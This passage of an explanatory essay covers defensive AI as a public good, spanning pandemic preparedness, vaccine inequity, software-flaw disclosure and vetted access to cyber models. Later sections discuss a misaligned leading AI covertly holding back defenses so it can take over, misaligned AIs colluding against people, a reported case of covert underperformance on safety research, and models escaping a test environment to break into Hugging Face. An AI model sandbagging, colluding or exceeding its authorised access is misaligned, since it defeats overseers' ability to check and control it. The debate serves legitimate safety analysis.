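| 90% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 |

Even the lower figure of tenfold therefore requires almost 90 percent adoption. For the disease in the earlier example, with an R₀ of 3, half adoption would reduce R to 1.04, almost enough to end the outbreak. The measures would overlap somewhat, though. An infected person who stays home gets no benefit from the clean air at the office and may infect the rest of the household.

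*d/acc* describes a fictional outbreak and assumes less cooperation from the public. In the story, 60 percent of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. This is enough because widespread air filtering has already greatly reduced transmission. Relying on buildings makes sense, since a ventilation system protects even people who ignore all advice. But trials have not yet shown that equipment in buildings can cut infections fourfold. The randomized trials don't rule it out either, because they tested weaker or badly used equipment in only some of the places where residents breathed.

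Buterin was responding to a scenario in which advanced AI transforms the economy by 2030 and then uses biological weapons against humanity. He argues that if AI can build factories and solar farms that quickly, another AI could install lamps, filters and sensors. He accepts that many of these measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. The estimate therefore assumes that AI can do physical work on a vast scale, which is a much bigger assumption than that AI can design a better lamp.

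### Warnings and DNA orders

Early-warning sequencing looks for dangerous genetic material in places such as wastewater and indoor air. Buterin notes that a standard PCR test finds only sequences its designers already know. Broader sequencing can also reveal a new virus. A laboratory that publishes a warning helps people who never paid for its equipment.

How much a warning helps depends on what its recipients already have. A country with respirators in storage can hand them out the same day, but a country without a stockpile may have none to hand out, even if it hears the news just as early. A public good can therefore be worth far more to people who already hold private goods, as a published software patch is to an organization with someone on duty to install it.

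Screening DNA orders protects people who may never know it happened. A company that screens compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and investigates suspicious customers. It has as little to gain as an internet provider that checks its traffic for forged addresses, and it may lose sales. A customer it refuses can also try a company that does not screen. Screening is therefore close to a weakest-link defense, and giving every company free screening software would help only if they all used it.

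### Who got the Covid-19 vaccines?

A small number of developers produced Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators gave the first emergency approvals that December. Health services had given over nine billion doses by the end of 2021, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*. By then rich countries had vaccinated 75 to 80 percent of their people and the poorest countries less than 10 percent.

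The gap in access to COVID-19 vaccines was widest at the start. Of the first 700 million doses, 87 percent went to high- and upper-middle-income countries and 0.2 percent, or about 1.4 million doses, went to low-income countries, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. The United Nations Development Programme reports that by June 2022 the 27 poorest countries had received 1.3 percent of all doses, though they had 8.6 percent of the world's people.

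UNDP considers unequal supply the main constraint for most of 2021. Rich countries made their own deals with manufacturers and hoarded doses, and some governments banned exports. Manufacturers also refused to share know-how, which limits who can copy a vaccine, because a factory needs more than a published recipe to make one reliably.

Two models suggest that sharing COVID-19 vaccines more equally would have prevented many deaths. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* estimates that full sharing of the available doses would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, if people had otherwise behaved the same way. It would also have led to somewhat more infections in the most vaccinated countries, as expected when a rival good moves from one group to another. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* found that 20 low- and middle-income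 countries would have avoided more than half of their deaths if they had vaccinated people at the rate of rich countries. Starting as early as rich countries, with no more doses, would also have prevented a significant share.

Covax, an international program for buying and distributing vaccines, was meant to narrow the gap. It aimed to deliver up to 100 million doses by the end of March 2021 but delivered 38 million. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run it, reports that Covax had delivered nearly 1.9 billion doses to 146 economies by the end of 2022, and that about 90 percent of the doses went to lower-income economies.

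The rollout was unequal, but the Center for Global Development points out that no earlier vaccine had reached so much of the world so quickly. High- and middle-income countries reached 20 percent coverage within months of each other, whereas the gap had been years for earlier vaccines. But a delay of months matters more in a pandemic than with a routine childhood vaccine, because many people may catch the disease before the doses arrive.

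Vaccinated countries could not protect the others by reaching the herd immunity threshold themselves, because travel and trade were far from random mixing. The vaccines also prevented severe illness much more reliably than they prevented infection, so most of the benefit stayed with the people who got the doses.

The World Health Assembly adopted a WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed an annex that would link rapid sharing of pathogens and their genetic sequences to fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), countries were still negotiating the annex in November 2026 and now aim to finish by May 2027. The annex would in effect trade a non-rival good for a rival one. A country that publishes a sequence gives every vaccine maker what it needs to start work,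 but without a deal, the country has no assurance of getting any doses.

### From an AI design to a dose

In June 2026 researchers reported the first human trial of a vaccine whose active component was designed entirely by computer. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and its spin-out DIOSynVax wanted a single vaccine to protect against a whole group of coronaviruses, including the one that causes Covid-19. They collected the viruses' genetic sequences from surveillance programs around the world. They used machine learning to design an antigen, the part of a vaccine that trains the immune system, with features that the viruses share.

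The trial found the vaccine safe in 39 healthy adults. The vaccine triggered immune responses to the viruses that cause Covid-19 and SARS, and to related bat viruses that might one day infect people. But eWeek's *AI-Designed Vaccine Antigen Clears First Human Safety Trial* stresses that the safety trial doesn't show whether the vaccine prevents infection or disease. A larger trial is needed to test that.

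If the vaccine works, its main effect may be to let manufacturers make doses before a new virus appears, when countries are not yet competing for them. Somebody would have to pay for doses against a disease that might never arrive. Whoever paid could still keep them, so an early stockpile would be as excludable as one made during an outbreak.

AI designed the vaccine's antigen, but the trial did not use AI to manufacture or deliver the vaccine. The researchers gave it through a needle-free jet, which might make vaccinating large numbers of people easier, but the AI played no part in developing that device. *d/acc* describes a world in which any modern medical facility could follow open-source instructions to make a new vaccine within weeks. That would spread manufacturing as well as design, and a country without a vaccine industry would no longer have to wait for exports.

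Until something like that exists, giving the design model to many more groups would add less protection than the model's power suggests. A hundred groups might produce more good candidates than one, since finding a design is close to a best-shot task. But each candidate would still need trial volunteers, a factory and people to give the doses, and access to the model would not provide these to a country that lacked them in 2021.

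## Would a concentrated holder share its protection?

Rich countries kept Covid-19 vaccine doses partly because each dose they gave away left one fewer for their own people. Sharing a software fix doesn't leave the holder with less, because anyone can copy it. A holder of defensive AI may still have reasons not to share. A government may want to exploit a flaw that the fix would close, and a company may earn more by selling protection than by giving it away. Either can also cut off people who rely on its protection.

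### Flaws that governments keep

The National Security Agency, which does much of the US government's hacking, found a flaw in Windows file sharing and wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had taken its tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April, and attackers used it in two destructive attacks, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June. The Washington Times (2017) reported that WannaCry struck computers in some 150 countries. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* counts WannaCry and NotPetya among the most damaging attacks of the past decade.

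The NSA could have started the repair years earlier by reporting the flaw to Microsoft, but it would have lost a valuable way to spy. Suppose a government can gather intelligence worth 30 from a flaw. An attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding the same flaw, which would lead to losses of 100 for the government's own citizens and 400 for people in other countries. If the government considers only its citizens, the expected loss is 20, so it keeps the flaw secret. If it counts everyone, the expected loss is 100, so it discloses the flaw. The first government ignores losses abroad, just as the large firm that declined to pay for a thorough repair ignored what the other firms would save.

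Keeping a flaw secret can be justified, even from other countries' point of view, because the intelligence gained by exploiting it may prevent an attack on them. Disclosure also helps only those who install the patch, and WannaCry's victims had not installed theirs. But a patch released five years earlier would have reached far more machines by 2017, and the attackers would not have obtained a ready-made exploit from a government's collection.

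The United States created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 to decide which software flaws to disclose. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work, and if they can't agree, they vote. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so, and if they keep it secret, they reconsider it every year. A charter from 2017 favors disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw. The Departments of Commerce, Energy and the Treasury take part alongside the NSA and the CIA, but nobody from outside the government does.

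Public figures exist only for fiscal 2023. ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, reports in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* that 39 flaws were disclosed that year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the agencies had kept in earlier years. ODNI does not know how many of the disclosed flaws vendors patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. It also did not publish how many flaws the agencies kept.

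Officials have said they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they review. If the 29 new disclosures were 90 percent of the new flaws reviewed that year, the agencies kept about three secret. The true number could be higher, because the process exempts flaws that agencies buy under a secrecy agreement and some that they get from foreign governments. In Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016), an academic estimated that the NSA held dozens in total.

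Even if both figures are right, they are only mildly reassuring. A process that disclosed 90 percent of flaws could easily have kept EternalBlue, because agencies most want to keep the flaws that are most useful for spying, and those tend to be in widely used software.

### What AI changes for a government

A flaw kept secret is dangerous until it is fixed, which can take years. Zetter Zero Day cites a 2017 study by the research organization RAND in which flaws from one private collection generally lasted seven years or more. RAND also estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 percent of such flaws within a year. At that rate, the chance that an outsider finds a given flaw within seven years is 1 − 0.943⁷, or 34 percent. If AI raised the yearly rate to 20 percent, the chance would be 79 percent.

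There are signs that AI is raising the rate at which separate parties find the same flaws, although nobody has published a comparable new estimate. In October 2026 OpenAI described critical flaws in PHP, the language on which WordPress runs. The security company Calif had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz had independently discovered the same problems. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has found new flaws with Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. A government can no longer assume that its rivals lack the skill to find the flaws it has found.

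The number of flaws is growing as well. According to IAPS, AI-discovered flaws were in single or double digits for most of 2025, but one model released in February 2026 found more than 500. Anthropic had counted 6,009 real flaws by November 2026, about 150 times the 39 that the US government disclosed in fiscal 2023. Agencies that can debate 39 flaws one at a time could not do the same for thousands, so most would follow whatever rule applies by default. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, and Jason Healey of Columbia University argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process has to change for this reason. The process is a policy and not a law, so a president can change the default. Healey told Zetter Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration keeping flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them.

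An agency with a large supply of flaws might also disclose more of them, because losing any one would matter little. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many others have similar AI. In the earlier example, the government keeps a flaw worth 30 if an attacker's chance of finding it is below 30 percent. If the government alone has the AI and that chance is only 2 percent, it would keep any flaw worth more than 2. If attackers have comparable models and the chance is 50 percent, it would disclose any flaw worth less than 50. Concentrated holding therefore makes it more tempting to keep flaws secret, while diffused holding encourages a government to disclose them only because its citizens are in more danger.

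In the United States, access did not at first favor the agencies responsible for defense. The CyberWire noted in April 2026 that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos. The same week, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian agency that helps others defend themselves, was not among the more than 40 organizations with access, though Anthropic had briefed it. The NSA also has a defensive mission, so its use of the model does not show that it was collecting flaws for attacks.

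### When others have to report to the state

A government can learn about flaws without holding the AI that finds them. Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to its industry ministry within two days. Until a flaw is public, it also forbids researchers to share details abroad with anyone except the product's maker. That November, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found the serious Log4j flaw and told the Apache Software Foundation. The ministry suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly told the ministry too.

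The rule gives the state early notice of a flaw, since writing and testing a fix often takes much longer than two days, but companies can still publish the fix. The Atlantic Council, a US research group, said in 2023 that the ministry's reports also reach a body run by China's main civilian spy agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had contributed to an increase in attacks by Chinese groups using previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but the groups may also have become better at finding flaws themselves.

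The United States has a voluntary counterpart. Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse that launched in July 2026, is supposed to check AI-generated vulnerability reports, remove duplicates and help distribute fixes. The Treasury Department leads it, and CISA helps run it. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, its members also include the defense secretary and the director of the NSA. Both have an interest in exploiting vulnerabilities as well as fixing them.

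Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that the government had said very little about how the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would work. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether it could withhold a report. But it would struggle to keep a flaw unrepaired for long, because most people report first to the vendor or maintainer, who can fix the flaw without the government. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing flaws, worries more about theft. An attacker who broke into Gold Eagle's database could take unrepaired flaws from many projects at once, as the Shadow Brokers took the NSA's tools.

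The clearinghouse could still do better than private finders at telling hospitals and power companies which patches to install first, because it could use what the government knows about foreign hackers. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, considers that an important role for a government. Alex Stamos, a security executive, would prefer to restore CISA's staff and partnerships, since Congress had already given the agency that job.

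### Protection that sells

A company has no spying mission, but it needs paying customers, and it is hard to charge for a public good. Suppose a company's engineers can spend a month on either a shared defense that prevents losses of 5,000 for other people or a product that prevents losses of 400 for its customers and sells for 300. The shared defense brings in no money, so a company that needs revenue builds the product.

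Biodefense start-ups face this problem. Valthos, which wants to help governments and companies detect and respond to biological threats, has raised $30 million. Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments for such threats, has raised $15 million, and Aclid, which screens DNA orders, has raised $4 million. Much of the harm they could prevent would not fall on any identifiable customer. A government can buy protection for everyone, but it is an unpredictable buyer. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of BARDA, the agency that funds medical defenses against pandemics and attacks, by about 36 percent. Congress instead raised it slightly.

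Public money can also go mainly to products that protect against the last attack. After someone mailed anthrax to US politicians and journalists in 2001, federal spending on biodefense rose from roughly $700 million to about $4 billion in a year. In 2021 a congressional investigation found that nearly half of the national stockpile's budget over the previous decade had gone to one company's anthrax vaccine. One five-year contract was worth $1.25 billion, within the range of what it would cost to buy a reusable respirator for each of the country's 50 million essential workers. The respirators would work against many airborne diseases, while the vaccine works against one that rarely spreads from person to person. The government chose the vaccine, so the seller was not solely responsible, but the example shows that paying a private company to protect the public doesn't ensure broad protection.

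A rule can create demand for a shared defense. A 2024 framework required federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders, which gave DNA makers a reason to pay for screening. In 2025 the administration ordered a replacement within 90 days, but none had appeared by February 2026. The largest DNA makers kept screening, probably because they expected a new requirement, but smaller ones had less reason to continue.

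Vitalik Buterin gives a more general explanation in *d/acc*, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin accepts that removing central points of control also makes many ordinary business models harder to run, because a company can't easily charge for something it doesn't control. The leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines, are proprietary. That is one reason he supports quadratic funding and similar schemes.

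He also proposes making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or cloud company would then have a reason to protect possible victims elsewhere by securing its machines, and to pay someone who could do it. The rule would work less well for a small clinic that could afford neither the security nor the damages.

### Companies that repair shared code

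Companies often fix code that everybody uses without a rule or a subsidy. OpenAI says the maintainers led the repairs in the PHP case, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others spent two months contributing research and technical help and preparing protections before the flaws became public. Anyone who runs PHP can install the repaired version. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI has since used the experience to draw up a five-stage plan for handling such flaws, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

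Self-interest could explain this sharing. Many of the websites run by Cloudflare's customers use PHP, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its models help defenders.

Keeping a fix private can even take a company more work than sharing it. If a company repairs only its own copy of a library, it has to add the repair again each time the library's maintainers release a new version. Suppose that takes three hours for each of 12 releases a year, while getting the fix into the public version takes ten hours once. By the fourth release, the company would have spent 12 hours maintaining its private fix, two more than sharing it would have taken. If the company shares the fix, everyone else who uses the code also helps test it.

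These incentives are weakest for code that the company doesn't use. A cloud provider has good reason to repair PHP but little reason to repair the program that controls an old water pump in another country. The incentives to share are also weaker when a company can sell early access to a fix, as some of the members-only schemes do. Commercial motives may leave fewer systems unprotected than the theory of public goods suggests, but those systems are likely to include old and obscure ones whose owners can't pay.

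### Protection that can stop

A buyer can lose a defense that depends on continued service, even after paying for it. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, saying that the Russian government could use the company to spy on Americans. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and updates on September 29. Antivirus software needs regular updates to recognize new malware, so installed copies would have kept running after that date but protected their users less and less.

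Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky replaced its program on many American customers' computers with UltraAV, a product from another company. Some customers complained that they had not expected it. The replacement prevented a gap in their protection, much as WordPress's forced update did, but it also showed how much control a security supplier has over its customers' machines. The US government had imposed the ban because it considered dependence on Kaspersky more dangerous for its citizens than losing the product.

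The United States also withdrew a defense from another country in March 2025, when it paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine a few days after a public argument between the two presidents. Ukraine used American intelligence to choose targets and to get warning of missile and drone attacks. The United States resumed sharing about a week later, when Ukraine said it would accept a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine needed new intelligence to warn of each new attack, and only the United States could provide much of it, so the threat of stopping it gave the United States political leverage.

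Defensive AI can involve several such suppliers in a chain. A foreign hospital may depend on a security vendor, which depends on an AI company, which depends on its government's permission to export. A US order broke that chain near the top in June 2026, when it led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reports that just after the dispute, Anthropic promised federal officials advance access to its threat-intelligence reports and agreed to join the new clearinghouse. The timing shows that a company that supplies protection to others may itself need to stay on good terms with a government, though it doesn't prove that the order caused the promise.

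A patch that maintainers have merged into public code is much harder to take back. Thousands of people may have copies of the code, including its history, and an open-source license normally lets them keep using it. In 2016 a developer removed a JavaScript package called left-pad from the main public registry, which broke many programs that depended on it, but the registry restored the package within hours. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers because of sanctions, but people in Russia could still download and run Linux, including every earlier fix.

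But the same people can lose future fixes. Suppose an AI company has repaired 200 flaws in a library, and developers introduce 10 new ones a year. If the company leaves, users keep all 200 repairs, but after three years the library has 30 new flaws that nobody may be looking for. Nobody could be shut out of the patches, because they were free, but users depended on the company to keep searching. They may even be less prepared to take over, since they had little reason to pay for a second team while the first worked for free.

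### One AI far ahead of the rest

Dependence would be most serious if almost all new defenses came from a single AI. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes such a situation. In its worst ending, an AI belonging to a fictional company called OpenBrain attacks humanity. OpenBrain thinks the AI shares its goals, but the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals are different.

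Vitalik Buterin objected that the scenario lets the leading AI's power grow enormously while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. In the scenario, AI cures aging by 2029, so Buterin thinks people should also have far better protection against viruses and hackers by then. He favors defenses that "armor the sheep," such as clean air and repaired software, over ones that hunt the wolves. Armor makes people harder to hurt whoever the attacker is. Hunting attackers usually requires surveillance, which a hostile AI could take over and use for its own attack.

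In *d/acc*, Buterin describes the aim as staying safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge." He objects to the alternative some people prefer, which is to make sure that one well-behaved AI wins the race and protects everybody, because people would have no means of resisting that AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He thinks defense could deter a misaligned AI even if it didn't guarantee a clean victory. An AI that already held a powerful position might not risk losing it on an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

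Buterin's argument depends on other people controlling the defenses. He lists three conditions: local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable all of their defenses by hacking, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. In software, he expects defenders to win eventually because developers will use AI to find flaws before they release a program. He concedes that an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws first. He therefore wants capable AI to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, though he doesn't think publishing a model's weights justifies speeding up the most advanced AI.

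### When armor is not enough

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armor is preferable where it is possible. But societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because it would be impractical for everybody to wear body armor all the time. He thinks superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) is similar. The world might survive if some weaker AIs were misaligned, but the most powerful ones have to be trustworthy.

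Whether a defense hardens targets or pursues attackers is separate from whether it is a public or private good. Body armor and a repaired software library both harden targets, but the armor protects only its wearer, while the repair protects everyone who uses the library. Catching a murderer protects all of his future victims, and none of them has to pay for it, so policing can be a public good even though a central authority runs it. Removing Gootloader worked the same way. Preferring public-good defenses therefore doesn't imply preferring decentralized ones.

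Kokotajlo's other objection is that a misaligned leading AI could decide which defenses exist. Without forbidding or openly sabotaging any defense, it could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it from taking over. OpenBrain's leaders would see a long list of benefits and might have no reason to suspect anything.

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, answered in the same discussion that people could check whether the AI was holding back. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts separately for 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment. The employees could then train the AI to stop holding back, which might also make it more honest in general. Davidson doubted that a real company would make this much effort, and he wasn't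 sure it would work.

Kokotajlo replied that an omission would be hard to interpret. He compared OpenBrain's AI to OpenAI, which could do much more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, though most people don't consider it evil for failing to do so. Outside experts could list better policies, but the company could still give plausible reasons for its different priorities.

A made-up example shows why both have a point. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is holding back. An AI that is holding back would omit a given good idea 60 percent of the time, and an honest one would overlook it 30 percent of the time. One omission would raise the probability that the AI is holding back to 18 percent, which few companies would treat as a reason to shut down their most valuable product. Three independent omissions would raise it to 47 percent. But an AI that needed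 only one gap could include every other good idea, so people would never see several omissions.

Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, argued that employees have much more influence over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed for the case where the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted the defenses, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees. So they mostly disagree about whether people would become suspicious before the evidence was clear. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a real case of covert underperformance, in which one of its models did worse work on some safety research.

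Public-good defenses are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can test published code or measure the air in a building. But a holder could also neglect them more easily without anyone noticing. A hospital that pays for alerts will complain if they stop, whereas nobody has a contract for the next search for flaws in an obscure software library. If the holder skipped that search, people could attribute the lapse to the shortage of money and time that already affects such work.

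A very generous provider could still leave everyone exposed. Suppose a leading AI finds 1,000 flaws in widely used software and publishes fixes for 990 of them at no charge. Every user is safer from ordinary criminals, but anyone who knows the other ten flaws can still use them against all of those users at once. If users had stopped funding other searches because the free one seemed sufficient, perhaps nobody else would find those ten.

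### How far behind could a defender be?

Buterin is counting on a second AI to install the sensors, lamps and air filters. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival could prepare against any particular attack, but he expects power to become too concentrated first. He fears that even a six-month lead would be too large, because the stronger AI could think of an attack that the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

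Davidson thinks a six-month delay wouldn't matter much, because both a takeover and the defenses against it would need physical equipment that takes years to build. That seems more convincing for air filters than for software, because an attacker can copy an exploit across the world in a day. In Anthropic's Windows tests, one model built eight full exploits while the company's other models built none. Equipment already in place would be valuable in either case, because a defender wouldn't have to match the leading AI on the day of an attack.

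Despite their disagreement, Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about assuming that one dominant AI is the only way forward, and he agrees that treating open-source AI as simply bad becomes riskier. He would prefer international rules for developing advanced AI. Davidson sees Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge all advanced AI work into one project, since with several companies the world might do tolerably well even if only one of them solved alignment.

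Having more companies would not automatically provide a check, though. Finnveden warned that if several AIs were misaligned and none was trustworthy, they might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Another participant, Abram Demski, noted that even hundreds of companies would be training their models with similar methods and data. Several AIs trained this way might all leave out the same defense, just as ten teams using the same model can all miss the same flaw.

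## Can protection be spread without spreading the model?

If only a few hold the strongest models, they may not share enough protection, but giving the models to everyone would also arm attackers. AI companies have begun to try arrangements in between. They let approved outsiders direct a model under supervision, or sell the model's output without letting customers direct it. Someone can also pay for defenses that an organization could not otherwise afford. Or a developer can publish a model's weights and accept that attackers will have them.

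| Arrangement | Who directs the model | Who gets its products | What someone could misuse | What users still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Approved organizations and individuals | They do, and so does everyone else if they publish a fix | A stolen or dishonest account, or a model that goes beyond its task | The company's approval, prices and servers |
| Output-only access | The AI company and makers of approved security products | Customers, as findings, patches and alerts | Reports of flaws that nobody has fixed | The AI company, the product's maker, and staff to act on the results |
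| Subsidized defenders | The defender or its supplier | The defender and anyone it protects | Whatever the subsidized kind of access allows | Continued funding |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with suitable hardware | Whoever runs the model, and anyone they share with | The whole model, permanently | Their own hardware and skills, and a developer willing to release the next version |

### Vetted access

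Under vetted access, a company checks who its customers are before letting them use a model for work that could also help an attacker. Each approved organization then holds defensive AI. Project Glasswing started this way with about 50 organizations in April 2026. The roughly 150 that Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion favors organizations whose software protects many others and leaves out a small town's water company.

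Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, all of which include the model Claude Mythos 5.1. (A red team attacks its own organization's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.) Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026) reports that the company merged Glasswing into this program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version, also for vetted organizations, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

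OpenAI introduced the two tiers of its Daybreak program in August, when the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models for tasks such as analyzing malware and responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for security research.

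The two tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test made up of requests for advanced work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0 percent. Blue users can do a lot of defensive work, but the model still refuses almost every request of this kind. Some defenders need to make such requests, because one way to check that a fix works is to try to break it.

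By November 30, OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol for Blue customers, but it relaxed those on the newer GPT-6.2 models only for Red customers. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so an independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source code has to use an older model than a large security firm does. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model, requires another approval in addition to Red.

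Governments have also been getting access. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine for defending civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says NATO has used as many as 300 billion tokens in a month.

As these programs grow, attackers have more accounts to try to steal. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key and accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has listed. If someone steals an account, the company can close it, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that restricting a model makes it a valuable target, and that the model's security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner.

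An honest user can also do harm if the model goes beyond its task. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and code. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident to teach it to stay within the systems its user has authorized.

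Vetted users remain dependent on the company and its government. After Anthropic withdrew its models in June, select US organizations were the first to get Mythos 5 back (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*). Vetted users also reveal their work to a possible competitor. In the fall, OpenAI told Blue members with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some were angry because they feared OpenAI would train a rival to their businesses. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI then said they could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

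### Findings without a prompt

In August 2026 Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's capabilities without giving customers the model. It reasoned that the greatest danger comes from a user who can steer a model toward harmful work, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a patch or an alert.

In Claude Security, the company's scanning product, a customer chooses a collection of its own code to scan. The scan, which now runs on Mythos 5.2, returns a list of flaws, each with its type, its severity, the model's confidence that it is real, and a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. An engineer makes the repairs in a separate coding tool, which runs on whatever models the customer already has, and a person must approve each patch.

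Output-only access makes an attack slower and more difficult, but it doesn't remove the risk, because the findings themselves can be dangerous. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source library. An attacker who obtained a business account could submit a popular library and might receive a list of unrepaired flaws. The attacker would then need another model to build the exploits, but the Firefox tests showed that weaker models can do some of that work. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures against abuse, which might catch such a customer.

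Scanning code is also of little use to a hospital, which buys most of its software and can't change it. The companies that write the software can scan and repair it for all of their customers. A hospital gains more from products that watch its network, and Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into those. For example, a product might use the model to sort thousands of alerts and show the hospital's technician the few that matter. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a similar program that lets approved partners such as Cloudflare and Cisco put OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. Ordinary Daybreak customers may not use their access to serve clients, so a small security firm that looks after local clinics would first have to become a partner.

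Output-only products work best when their designers know in advance what the user will need, which is much harder to predict during an intrusion. Suppose the technician finds an unfamiliar script on a server. He may need to know what it does, then whether a password it stole opens the pharmacy system, and then how to cut off that system without interrupting patients' medication. Each question depends on the last answer. A product that returns only alerts can report the script, but to work through the rest, the technician needs to direct a model freely or call someone who can.

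According to Mani Sundaram, who runs the security business at the internet company Akamai, closed AI tools hindered Hugging Face's defenders while they were trying to stop an intruder, so they turned to an open-weight model. Sundaram concludes that defenders need open models because they can't wait for a company's permission in an emergency. Akamai sells computing services that run such models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Vetted access might also have solved the problem if the defenders had arranged it beforehand, since Daybreak Blue now covers incident response. But an organization that has never had a serious break-in may not think to apply.

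### Paying for stronger protection

Some organizations could qualify for better tools but can't afford to use them. In *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary game theory model to study whether subsidizing a few defenders could protect many. Players in this kind of model compare results and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating the best strategy.

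The model has 100 attackers, who choose whether to attack, and 100 defenders, who choose between strong protection using advanced AI and weak protection using basic tools. A defender under attack can expect a payoff of

pB − C − (1 − p)W

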